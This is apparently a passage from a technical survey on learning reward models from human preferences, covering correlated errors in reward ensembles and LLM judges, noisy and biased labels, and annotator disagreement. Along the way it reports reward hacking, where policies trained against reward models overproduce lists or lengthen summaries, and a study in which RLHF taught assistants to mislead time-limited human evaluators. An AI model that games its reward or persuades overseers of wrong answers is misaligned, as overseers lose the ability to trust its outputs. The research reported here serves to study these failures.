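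A varied batch of informative questions can also be about differences that nobody cares about. Soares (2015) raised this worry in *The Value Learning Problem*, about systems that learn human values from labelled outcomes. In his example, the training data rate happy people highly and suffering people poorly, but include no machines that only imitate happiness. He wanted the system to notice this gap and ask about it. But the data have countless other gaps, so Soares imagined a learner that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and the programmers lose interest before it asks whether brains are necessary.

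Information gain doesn't solve this problem. If half the members predict that people strongly prefer windy outcomes and half predict the opposite, a question about wind gets the same score as an equally divided question about brains. A regret rule accounts for how bad a mistake would be, but it calculates this from the candidates themselves, so a candidate that assigns enormous value to wind would make ignoring wind look like a very bad mistake.

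The learner needs some prior reason to think that wind matters less than brains. Soares suggested studying how people learn concepts from a few examples. He also noted that a system with a detailed model of its operators might already be able to infer that they care more about brains than wind, and he thought the hard part would be making the system use this knowledge correctly. A pretrained language model has probably learned much of this from text, so a reward model built on one may start with fewer absurd candidates, but it also inherits the base model's value biases.

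A modern ensemble could waste labels on more ordinary questions, such as whether people prefer dashes or asterisks in lists. Formenti and colleagues exclude such cases when they count errors, by requiring people's true preference to differ from an even split by at least a set amount. The developer can't apply that test before asking because it depends on the preference that the label is supposed to reveal.

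### When every member makes the same mistake

All these rules rely on disagreement, so they miss errors that the members share. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied such errors in language reward models at Google. They pretrained five versions of the T5 model with different seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each version, again with different seeds. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size let them separate the effect of the pretraining seed from that of the reward-training seed.

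The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose differently more than half the time. A reward model's picks also got higher scores from models that shared its pretraining seed than from models that did not, because models with the same pretraining had some errors in common.

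Eisenstein and colleagues compared five-member ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They first fixed the arbitrary constant that each reward model can add to all its scores for a prompt, since a median or minimum across members is otherwise meaningless. A larger reward model then compared the summaries each ensemble picked with the original model's summaries. With the largest members, summaries picked by the average score of a pretraining ensemble won 90% of the time, against 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the other models' errors, but the ensembles also did better when a separately trained language model was the judge.

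Reinforcement learning still found errors that the more diverse ensemble missed. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After training on the ensemble's reward, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. The same happened with three of the five members when each was used alone. In another task, summaries became twice as long. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries with fewer numbers.

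Eisenstein and colleagues explain this with an earlier finding that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two answers but underestimate it far from the training data. There, all the members may make the same wrong extrapolation. In the robot feeding task of Tien and colleagues, several networks trained on the same movements might all have rewarded moving the spoon behind the head. They would then have agreed about that movement, so an acquisition rule based on disagreement would have selected a question about something else.

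Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose that each member's error on an answer is the sum of a part c that all members share and a part u that is its own. If these parts are independent and there are J members, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

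where disagreement means the variance of the members' scores for the same answer. The shared part appears in the error of the average but not in the disagreement.

| Four-member ensemble | Shared variance | Individual variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual errors only | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.01 |

A learner that selects answers by disagreement would request labels for the first kind and skip the second, even though the average score's error variance is four times as large for the second kind.

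Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation using only the members' scores can detect an error that all the members share. Suppose every member gives lists two extra points. People might like lists that much, or all the members might overrate them, and the scores would be the same in either case. Only outside evidence, such as people's judgements of lists, can distinguish the two.

### Correlated errors in newer models

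Eisenstein and colleagues used small models by today's standards, but research from 2026 finds shared errors among much stronger ones. These studies test language models prompted to act as judges, which usually differ more from each other than the members of a reward ensemble do. They summarise the dependence as an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

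effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges count as nine if their errors are independent, but as one if their errors are perfectly correlated. When the correlation ρ between their errors is positive, the effective number of judges can't exceed 1/ρ, however many there are.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

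All nine models gave the wrong answer on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the models agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. A rule that chooses questions by disagreement would never ask about the 9% of unanimous items that the models got wrong. More complex ways of combining the votes, even with access to the correct answers, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the models' errors were not independent.

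Some of these items were ambiguous, and Kohli counted any answer that differed from the human majority as an error. Hard items would cause shared errors even among unrelated judges. However, differences in how much people disagreed about the items explained only 7 to 14% of the lost accuracy on this dataset, depending on how finely Kohli grouped the items.

Varying the prompt adds less independence than changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses judges to check product labels for online shops. It combined 21 judge configurations and found them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel still beat every individual judge, whereas the best judge in Kohli's study matched or outperformed the full panel there.

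A new training seed also adds little. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second judge to a panel raised the panel's effective number by only 0.11. Reward ensembles are usually built in a similar way, from members that share a base model and labels but differ in their seed.

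More accurate judges made more similar errors in the same study. On 400 pairs of answers from the RewardBench benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better answer 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open-weight models were right 66% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

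Mislabelled pairs in the benchmark could explain part of this difference, because accurate judges would all appear wrong on them. If 2% of the labels were wrong, judges who made independent errors on 6% of pairs would show a correlation of about 0.2. That is well below 0.56, so mislabelling at this rate would not explain the whole result.

A developer could mix strong and weak models to get more disagreement. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with the five smaller ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. If the mixed panel were used to choose questions, the weak models would often disagree with the strong ones on pairs that the strong ones already get right, and labels on those pairs would mostly correct the weak models' mistakes.

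The average correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the correlation can fall while majority votes become less reliable. A developer therefore needs trusted labels to see which errors the judges share, and collecting enough can be expensive. Afrin and Shihab used 80 mathematics problems with known answers to try to put an upper limit on an ensemble's shared error. The limit was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

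Finding a particular shared error can take far fewer labels if the error has become common. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that were lists from about 8% to about half. Random questions about the trained assistant's answers would therefore include a list about six times as often as random questions about the original data.

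## How wrong labels remove the right candidate, and what prevents it

A single wrong label can also leave all the remaining candidates sharing an error. In the two-feature example, three correct labels left an arc of candidates from −18.4 to 26.6 degrees, with the right one, a reward for accuracy alone, at 0. Suppose the person mislabels the third comparison by picking the item with less accuracy and less length. That label keeps the opposite half of the circle, so the surviving arc runs from −63.4 to −18.4 degrees. This excludes the right candidate permanently, because later labels only remove candidates.

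Every candidate in the new arc penalises length. For each point they add per unit of accuracy, they subtract between a third of a point and two points per unit of length, so an accurate answer that has to be long can lose to a short wrong one. Yet the new arc looks as good as the old one, because it is also 45 degrees wide and every candidate in it fits all three labels.

With disagreement-based questions, the learner then cannot detect the mistake. It asks only about pairs on which the remaining candidates differ, and a correct answer to any of those favours the candidates closest to 0 degrees. The arc therefore shrinks towards its upper end at −18.4 degrees without a contradiction, and the learner converges on a wrong reward. Random comparisons would expose the mistake, because about one in ten separates 0 degrees from −18.4 degrees, and a correct answer to one of these contradicts every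 remaining candidate. The version space is then empty, which shows that a label was wrong but not which one.

One wrong label is enough to remove the right candidate. If each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the right candidate survives 100 labels with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the chance is 1%, it still survives only 37% of the time. Bisection needs seven labels to bring the error below 1%, which leaves fewer chances for a wrong label, but it uses the pairs people find hardest.

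### Where the errors fall

The simplest assumption is that each label is wrong independently with the same probability η, however easy the pair. Given enough labels, the right candidate still agrees with more of them than any other candidate does, because the errors average out. The number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)². An error rate of 30% therefore requires four times as many labels as a rate of 10%, and a rate of 40% requires sixteen times as many.

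Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make errors most often when two items have nearly equal rewards, and disagreement-based querying tends to select such pairs. If two candidates are both close to the right one but disagree about which of two items is better, the right candidate must give those items similar rewards. Suppose the remaining candidates lie within 10 degrees of the right one, and the items in every comparison are three units apart in the space of accuracy and length. People would get about 16% of random comparisons wrong. But where the candidates disagree, the true reward gap is at most 0.52, so people would get at least 37% of those comparisons wrong. As the remaining candidates get closer to the right one, the error rate on the comparisons they disagree about approaches 50%.

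An error on a near tie should do less damage, because the two items are almost equally good. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested this on simulated robots by flipping the labels of the pairs whose movements were most alike. With 40% of labels flipped, a walking robot earned an average return of 360, compared with 120 when the same share was flipped at random. Two other robots did slightly worse with the targeted flips than with random ones, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

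A small vision-language model also labelled pairs of images of a pole balancing on a cart. It got 46% of the labels wrong, mostly on images that looked alike. The agent trained on those labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Two larger models made far fewer errors, but in single runs their labels gave lower returns than random flips at the same rates, so a model's errors may not always be less harmful than random ones.

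Errors can also fall where they do the most harm. Let ν be the share of labels in the whole pool that contradict even the best candidate, and suppose a developer wants an error rate below ν + ε. If nothing else is known about the errors, any learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels in the worst case, whichever questions it asks.

A small example shows where the factor ν²/ε² comes from. Suppose that ν = 10%, ε = 1%, and all the errors fall on one kind of question, which makes up 21% of the pool. People choose the shorter answer to these questions either 52.4% or 47.6% of the time, and two candidates differ only in which answer they rank higher. The better candidate contradicts 10% of all labels and the worse one 11%. To choose between them, the learner must find out whether people choose the shorter answer more or less than half the time. The share who do differs from half by about ε/4ν,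 and the number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse of its square, which gives ν²/ε². For 95% confidence, the learner needs about 1,200 labels on this kind of question, whereas a single error-free label would be enough. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number needed.

Choosing questions still helps in this example. Random sampling reaches the disputed kind of question only 21% of the time, so it needs about 5,700 labels, about five times as many as choosing questions does. This reduction is far smaller than the exponential one possible with correct labels. Noise matters less while ε is larger than ν, because the term ν²/ε² is then below one. A learner may therefore make fast progress early and slow down once its error gets close to ν.

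### What wrong labels cost simulated robots

The effect of people's errors is hard to measure because nobody knows what their labels should have been. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning robot control from preferences, therefore replaces people with programs. Each simulated teacher compares two short clips of movement using the true reward, and all but one have a single flaw.

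| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns much reward |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Discounts earlier moments by 10% per step |
| Mistake | Answers as Oracle does, then flips 10% of the labels |
| Stoc | Chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |

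Lee and colleagues trained robots on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks with two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO. Both algorithms worked fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two teachers that make random errors. Xie and colleagues report that PEBBLE's performance in this benchmark fell by 20% when 10% of the labels were wrong. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal led to better results than Oracle. A labeller who can decline to answer or call a tie may therefore be more useful than one who has to choose every time.

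On the same task, with the Equal teacher and a budget of 2,000 questions, choosing pairs by uncertainty produced more ties than random sampling, yet the robot walked better. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain pairs are more informative for the reward model, even when many of the answers are ties. However, the Equal teacher reports each tie correctly. A person who had to pick one of two nearly tied clips would choose at random, and the reward model would be trained on that choice as if it were a real preference.

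### Reweighting, repeating and filtering

When a label contradicts a candidate, the Bayesian update described earlier lowers the candidate's weight instead of deleting the candidate. Suppose the right candidate and the one in the middle of the wrong arc, at −40.9 degrees, start with equal weights. After two correct labels and the flipped third one, the right candidate has 27% of the weight. If the person then answers the third comparison again, this time correctly, the right candidate's share rises to 53%.

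Reweighting makes every label count for less, including the correct ones. If people flip 10% of labels at random, a question that splits the candidates evenly provides 0.53 bits of information instead of one. At 30%, it provides 0.12 bits, so the learner needs about eight times as many questions as it would with perfect labels.

The update also needs a realistic model of how people err. Suppose somebody presses the wrong button on an easy pair with a reward gap of 10. The Bradley–Terry model gives this a probability of about one in 22,000, so the right candidate loses almost all its weight to any candidate that predicted the label. If the model allowed a 5% chance of an accidental flip on every pair, the right candidate's weight relative to any other would fall by a factor of 19 at most, and a few correct labels could reverse that. Ordinary training has a similar weakness, because the pairs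 a network gets most wrong change its parameters the most. Lee and colleagues tried a mild correction, training the network to predict each label with 95% probability rather than certainty, but the gains with the Mistake teacher were marginal.

A developer can instead ask several people about each pair and use the majority answer. The table shows the effect of five independent votes, and how often the right candidate would then survive 100 pairs if the developer deleted every contradicted candidate.

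| Chance that one label is wrong | Chance that a majority of five is wrong | Survival with one label per pair | Survival with five labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 10% | 0.9% | below 0.01% | 42% |
| 30% | 16% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 45% | 41% | practically zero | practically zero |

Voting works well when errors are already rare, but on near ties it uses five times as many labels for little gain. A learner that reweights candidates can get more information from the same number of labels by spreading them across different pairs. At a 30% error rate, five votes on one pair that splits the candidates evenly provide 0.45 bits in total, while single labels on five unrelated pairs of that kind would provide 0.59 bits.

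These figures all hold only if the votes are independent. If the Myopic teacher judged a pair wrongly, it would give the same wrong answer every time it was asked. In a clip of 50 steps, it gives the first step about 0.6% of the weight of the last, so it would prefer a robot that stumbles and recovers to one that walks well and trips at the end. People who share a misconception can also outvote those who answer correctly.

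Filtering requires no extra labels. Li and colleagues describe RIME, a 2024 method that compares each label with the reward model's own prediction. It keeps labels that are close to the prediction and flips some that are far from it. RIME performed well when up to 30% of labels had been flipped at random.

A label can also be surprising because the reward model is wrong. Suppose the company's reward model has learned from its twenty comparisons to reward length, and scores the long wrong answer about the drug dose four points above the short correct one. If a person then picks the correct answer, a choice to which the model gave a probability of 1.8%, a filter of this kind could discard or reverse the label, even though it is the only one of the 21 that shows what is wrong with the reward. Disagreement-based querying is designed to find labels that will change the reward model, so the most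 useful labels it produces are among the most likely to look suspicious.

Li and colleagues tested RIME with errors that depend on the pair. In one version, they flipped the labels on the pairs the reward model was least sure about, which are also the pairs that uncertainty-based querying would select. In another, they chose the pairs by combining the model's uncertainty with the similarity of the movements. The table gives the average return over five runs.

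| Robot | Labels flipped | Random flips | Flips where the model is least sure | Flips by uncertainty and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 10% | 848 | 918 | 762 |
| Walker | 30% | 363 | 498 | 369 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 652 | 550 | 562 |
| HalfCheetah | 30% | 473 | 182 | 295 |
| Quadruped | 10% | 575 | 460 | 326 |
| Quadruped | 30% | 313 | 195 | 156 |

Errors on uncertain pairs did more damage than random errors for HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but less for Walker. Some of these differences may be chance, because the runs varied a great deal. Quadruped's average of 575, for example, has a standard deviation of 270. The robots did worse with targeted errors than with random flips in 83% of cases across all eight kinds of targeted error tested at a 10% rate.

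RIME, which filters labels, also did not reliably beat three algorithms that have no filter. It failed to come first in 94% of the tests on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. SURF, one of the three, often came last. It labels extra training pairs with its own reward model, and Li and colleagues suggest that this multiplies the original errors.

Better features may make a reward model less sensitive to wrong labels. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) used unlabelled movements to train part of the reward network to predict the effects of a robot's actions. Averaged over several tasks and four kinds of simulated teacher, two of which gave wrong labels, PEBBLE alone achieved 53% of the return from training on the true reward. Adding the better of two versions of this training raised the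 average to 68%. The other version lowered it to 47%, because on the robot-arm tasks its network often learned to represent every state in the same way. The researchers report that the benefit was especially large when labels were few or wrong.

### Hypothesis space batch cutting

The method of Xie and colleagues, hypothesis space batch cutting, keeps the idea of deleting candidates but requires more than one contrary label. As described earlier, each preference label cuts the space of network parameters in two. The method collects labels in batches, usually of ten, and gives each candidate a vote for every label in the batch that it fits. This count is the voting function. For a candidate with parameters θ and a batch of N labels,

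V(θ) = number of the N labels that θ fits

If all labels are correct, only candidates with V(θ) = N stay, which is ordinary deletion. To allow for errors, the developer picks a conservativeness level γ, the largest share of a batch that could be wrong, and keeps every candidate that satisfies

V(θ) ≥ (1 − γ)N, rounded down

With ten labels and γ = 20%, a candidate stays if it fits at least eight of them. If at most two labels are wrong, the right candidate fits at least eight, so it stays, and the method never has to identify the wrong labels. The same holds for every later batch.

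In the example with three labels on the circle, if the third label is flipped, ordinary deletion leaves a 45-degree arc that doesn't include the right candidate. Keeping every candidate that fits at least two of the three labels leaves the arc from −153.4 to 26.6 degrees, which does include it. But that arc is 180 degrees wide, and some of the candidates in it penalise accuracy. The same rule would also leave 180 degrees if all three labels were correct, so allowing for one error reduces the information the labels provide from three bits to one.

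For the version without errors, Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the number of labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining candidate misorders at most a share ε of comparisons after a number of labels of order

ζ × (d log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) × log(1/ε)

Here ζ is the disagreement coefficient, which the earlier section wrote as θ, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of comparisons that the class can answer in every possible combination. The proof follows the earlier argument for finite classes, with each batch halving the largest remaining error. The VC dimension replaces the number of candidates, which is infinite for a network whose parameters can take any value.

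This bound doesn't explain the experiments. A linear reward with two features has a VC dimension of two, but the networks in the tests had more than 130,000 parameters, and the VC dimension generally grows with the number of parameters. The proof also needs batches large enough to halve the error, which for a network of this size means far more than ten labels. Xie and colleagues give no such bound for the version that tolerates errors. They expect a higher γ to require more questions, because each batch removes fewer candidates.

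In practice, the method represents the surviving region with 16 networks. The vote count jumps in whole steps, so gradient-based training can't use it directly. The method replaces each step with a smooth curve, trains the networks to satisfy all the batches so far, and then checks them against the exact rule. It replaces any that fail with slightly altered copies of those that pass. To choose questions, it compares the networks' predictions on random pairs of clips and accepts a pair only if at least five of the 16 disagree with the majority.

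The main tests covered three simulated control tasks. The comparison method was modelled on PEBBLE and trained three networks with the Bradley–Terry penalty. It used the same planner as batch cutting and similar disagreement-based questions. Each cell of the table gives the comparison method's average return over five runs, followed by batch cutting's.

| Task | Return with the true reward | No false labels | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
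|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 149 | 143 / 138 | 101 / 137 | 52 / 131 | 43 / 111 |
| Walk | 473 | 444 / 459 | 421 / 441 | 402 / 447 | 277 / 417 |
| Stand up (humanoid) | 210 | 107 / 135 | 86 / 148 | 84 / 118 | 69 / 107 |

With correct labels, the two methods performed similarly on the first two tasks. When 30% of the labels were false, batch cutting kept about 80% of the return it earned with correct labels on the pole task, while the comparison method kept 30%. Batch cutting also did better on two tasks with a robot hand and one with a four-legged robot, with and without false labels.

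The decline with more errors is probably steeper than the table suggests, because the runs with 20% false labels used more questions. The walking task, for example, got 1,200 labels instead of 800. Batch cutting used 16 networks, while the method it was compared with used three, which may account for some of its lead. Xie and colleagues did not compare batch cutting with RIME or with repeated labelling.

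The labels came from a program that applied the true reward and then flipped a random selection of the labels in each batch. In the main results, the researchers set γ to the true share of false labels, which a developer working with real people wouldn't know. On the walking task with 20% false labels, setting γ to 30% made little difference, but setting it to zero hurt performance significantly. Overestimating the error rate therefore seems safer than ignoring it, at least on that task.

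Real errors would also be spread unevenly over the batches. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of ten-label batches contain three or more errors, and the eight-of-ten rule removes the right candidate after any such batch. This is almost certain to happen over the 120 batches of the walking task. The networks may still behave well, since a candidate near the right one can be good enough, but the guarantee no longer applies. Larger batches would help because the share of errors would vary less between batches.

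An error allowance based on random pairs can be too small for the pairs the method asks about, because people make more errors near ties. A developer who measures a 16% error rate on random pairs might allow two errors in ten labels, but in the earlier example, the pairs on which the remaining candidates disagreed had an error rate of at least 37%. Raising the allowance to four in ten keeps more wrong candidates. A candidate that orders pairs no better than chance fits at least eight of ten labels 5% of the time, but at least six of them 38% of the time.

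## When labellers misjudge in the same way or want different things

Repeated votes correct random errors because different people make different mistakes. If most people make the same mistake, more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose 60% of labellers would pick the long, confident, wrong answer about the drug dose. A single label is then wrong 60% of the time, the majority vote of five labellers 68% of the time, and that of 101 labellers about 98% of the time.

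Reweighting the candidates has the same problem. Suppose one candidate predicts that 60% of people will pick the correct answer and another predicts that 60% will pick the wrong one. If 60 of 100 people pick the wrong answer, the second candidate ends up with over 3,000 times the weight of the first. It also predicts held-out labels better, because the people who supplied them make the same mistake.

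### Errors that labellers share

A confident tone can lead labellers to make the same mistake, since readers tend to overrate the accuracy of assertive answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people also preferred such answers and gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preference scores.

People also approve wrong answers that they lack the time to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the assistants more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Labels on a trained assistant's answers can easily reveal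 that it overuses lists, but they may not reveal false claims that it has learned to make convincing.

Labellers' own explanations may not reveal the cause either. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of labellers' written reasons mentioned style, which the researchers took as a sign that their instructions to focus on substance had worked. But people may not know why they chose an answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two answers and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice in 91% of these trials, and their explanations were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write. This suggests that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice, though it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

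Wu also flipped some of the labels in the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, then trained reward models on them. Flipping 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, which a developer could easily overlook. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. But in the robot tests of Li and colleagues, flipping labels on pairs of similar movements sometimes did less harm than flipping them at random. The results may differ partly because a small margin in a reward model doesn't necessarily mean that people find the two answers nearly equal.

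Flipping half the labels at random removed all information about which answer was better. The scores' correlation with length still rose from 0.16 to 0.39, so inductive bias evidently caused the increase.

### What labellers believe about the system

Labellers can also agree on what good behaviour is but be wrong about what the system can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but a car that drives less well could go over the edge. A labeller who overestimates the car's driving ability will prefer the clip of the cliff road, and training on that label could lead to a crash.

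To model this, Dandekar and colleagues replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the advantage of each action, which is the return the labeller expects after the action minus the return they expect from the system's usual behaviour in that situation. Both returns depend on how skilled the labeller thinks the system is. Suppose the cliff road is worth 1 if the car arrives and −1 if it crashes, and the safe road is worth 0. A labeller who gives the car a 90% chance of arriving values the cliff road at 0.8, but if the true chance is 40%, it is worth −0.2.

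Dandekar and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with error-free choices, misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future reward. If γ is 0.99, the loss can be up to 100 times δ.

They then tested the effect in a small grid with a cliff. The agent sometimes took random actions, and a simulated labeller assumed a rate of random actions that could be wrong. The table gives the agent's average return after training.

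| Random actions the labeller assumes | Agent takes 0% | Agent takes 10% | Agent takes 30% | Agent takes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best return for three of the four agents. For the agent that acted randomly 10% of the time, assuming perfect control gave a better return. Underrating the perfect agent reduced the return most, while overrating the clumsier agents reduced it much less.

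The researchers also tested whether beliefs affect real people's labels. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, with a faster drive and a more cautious one in each pair. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group, and the analysis used only answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

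People who had seen a video of the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen a video of good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Seeing a crash may also make people more cautious in general, although the two groups' written comments suggest that the videos did change their opinion of how well the car could drive.

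If a company shows all its labellers the same polished demonstration, they may all overrate the system. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers a representative sample of the system's current behaviour and updating the sample as training proceeds. They warn that hiding the failures would manipulate the labels.

### How often people agree

Labellers with the same values can still disagree, because one person's answers to the same comparison can change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight.

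If every choice had the same independent chance of departing from a stable preference, 68% agreement would imply that the chance was about one in five. Two people with identical preferences and this error rate would also agree 68% of the time. The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported therefore doesn't by itself show that annotators wanted different things, though the two figures come from different tasks.

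Other recent agreement rates are lower, and closer to the 50% that picking at random would give. People judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026). Wu's participants matched the existing labels in Bai and colleagues' dataset 56.1% of the time.

Some published figures are much higher, such as the weighted kappa of 0.89 reported by Wang and colleagues, partly because disagreements were removed. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people reviewed each annotation. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which kept the disputed samples, reports a kappa of 0.389 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2's scores and 0.268 for MultiPref.

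Removing disputed labels helps when they are careless errors, but it also discards real differences of opinion. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs with only ties and slight preferences. They read samples of these pairs and listed the likely causes of disagreement, sometimes several for one pair.

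| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

So most of the disagreements had a plausible cause other than carelessness. But the researchers inferred the causes from the answers rather than asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with each other about them. Even if two people had a plausible reason to differ, either might give a different answer if asked again a week later.

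In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for that kind of instability in the PRISM dataset. They found 44 cases in which a person gave the same answer scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 25 of these, they judged that the content gave no basis for a preference. One person had rated the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 cases involved real considerations that pointed in different directions. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 and then 54. Since the sample contained only inconsistent ratings, it doesn't show how common either kind is overall.

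Inconsistency doesn't always average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

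### When no single reward fits everyone

Even people with stable preferences can give labels that no reward function fits. Suppose three people rank a concise answer (A), a thorough one (B) and a friendly one (C).

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three labellers prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can fit all three majority labels, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. The third label therefore empties the version space, although nobody made a mistake. If the learner allows one contradicted label in three, as batch cutting might, the only orders that survive are the three labellers' own rankings. Asking the same people again can't narrow these down. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all nine individual choices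 gives the three answers equal rewards and predicts a 50% split on every pair, when the real split is two to one.

In other cases a single reward fits the labels well but favours the option that does less good overall. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit and 40% prefer B to A by 10 units. If everyone always picks what they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons. But the average benefit favours B:

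0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4

Errors can partly reveal how strongly people feel. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, people with the 1-unit preference pick A 73% of the time, while those with the 10-unit preference almost never do. A then wins 44% of comparisons, so the labels favour B. This correction is limited because people who already pick B almost every time can't pick it much more often if their preference is stronger. If only 20% of people had the 10-unit preference, A would win 58% of comparisons, even though B would still be better on average by 1.2 units.

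*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income customers, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The assistant learns not to mention the grant. This slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need it.

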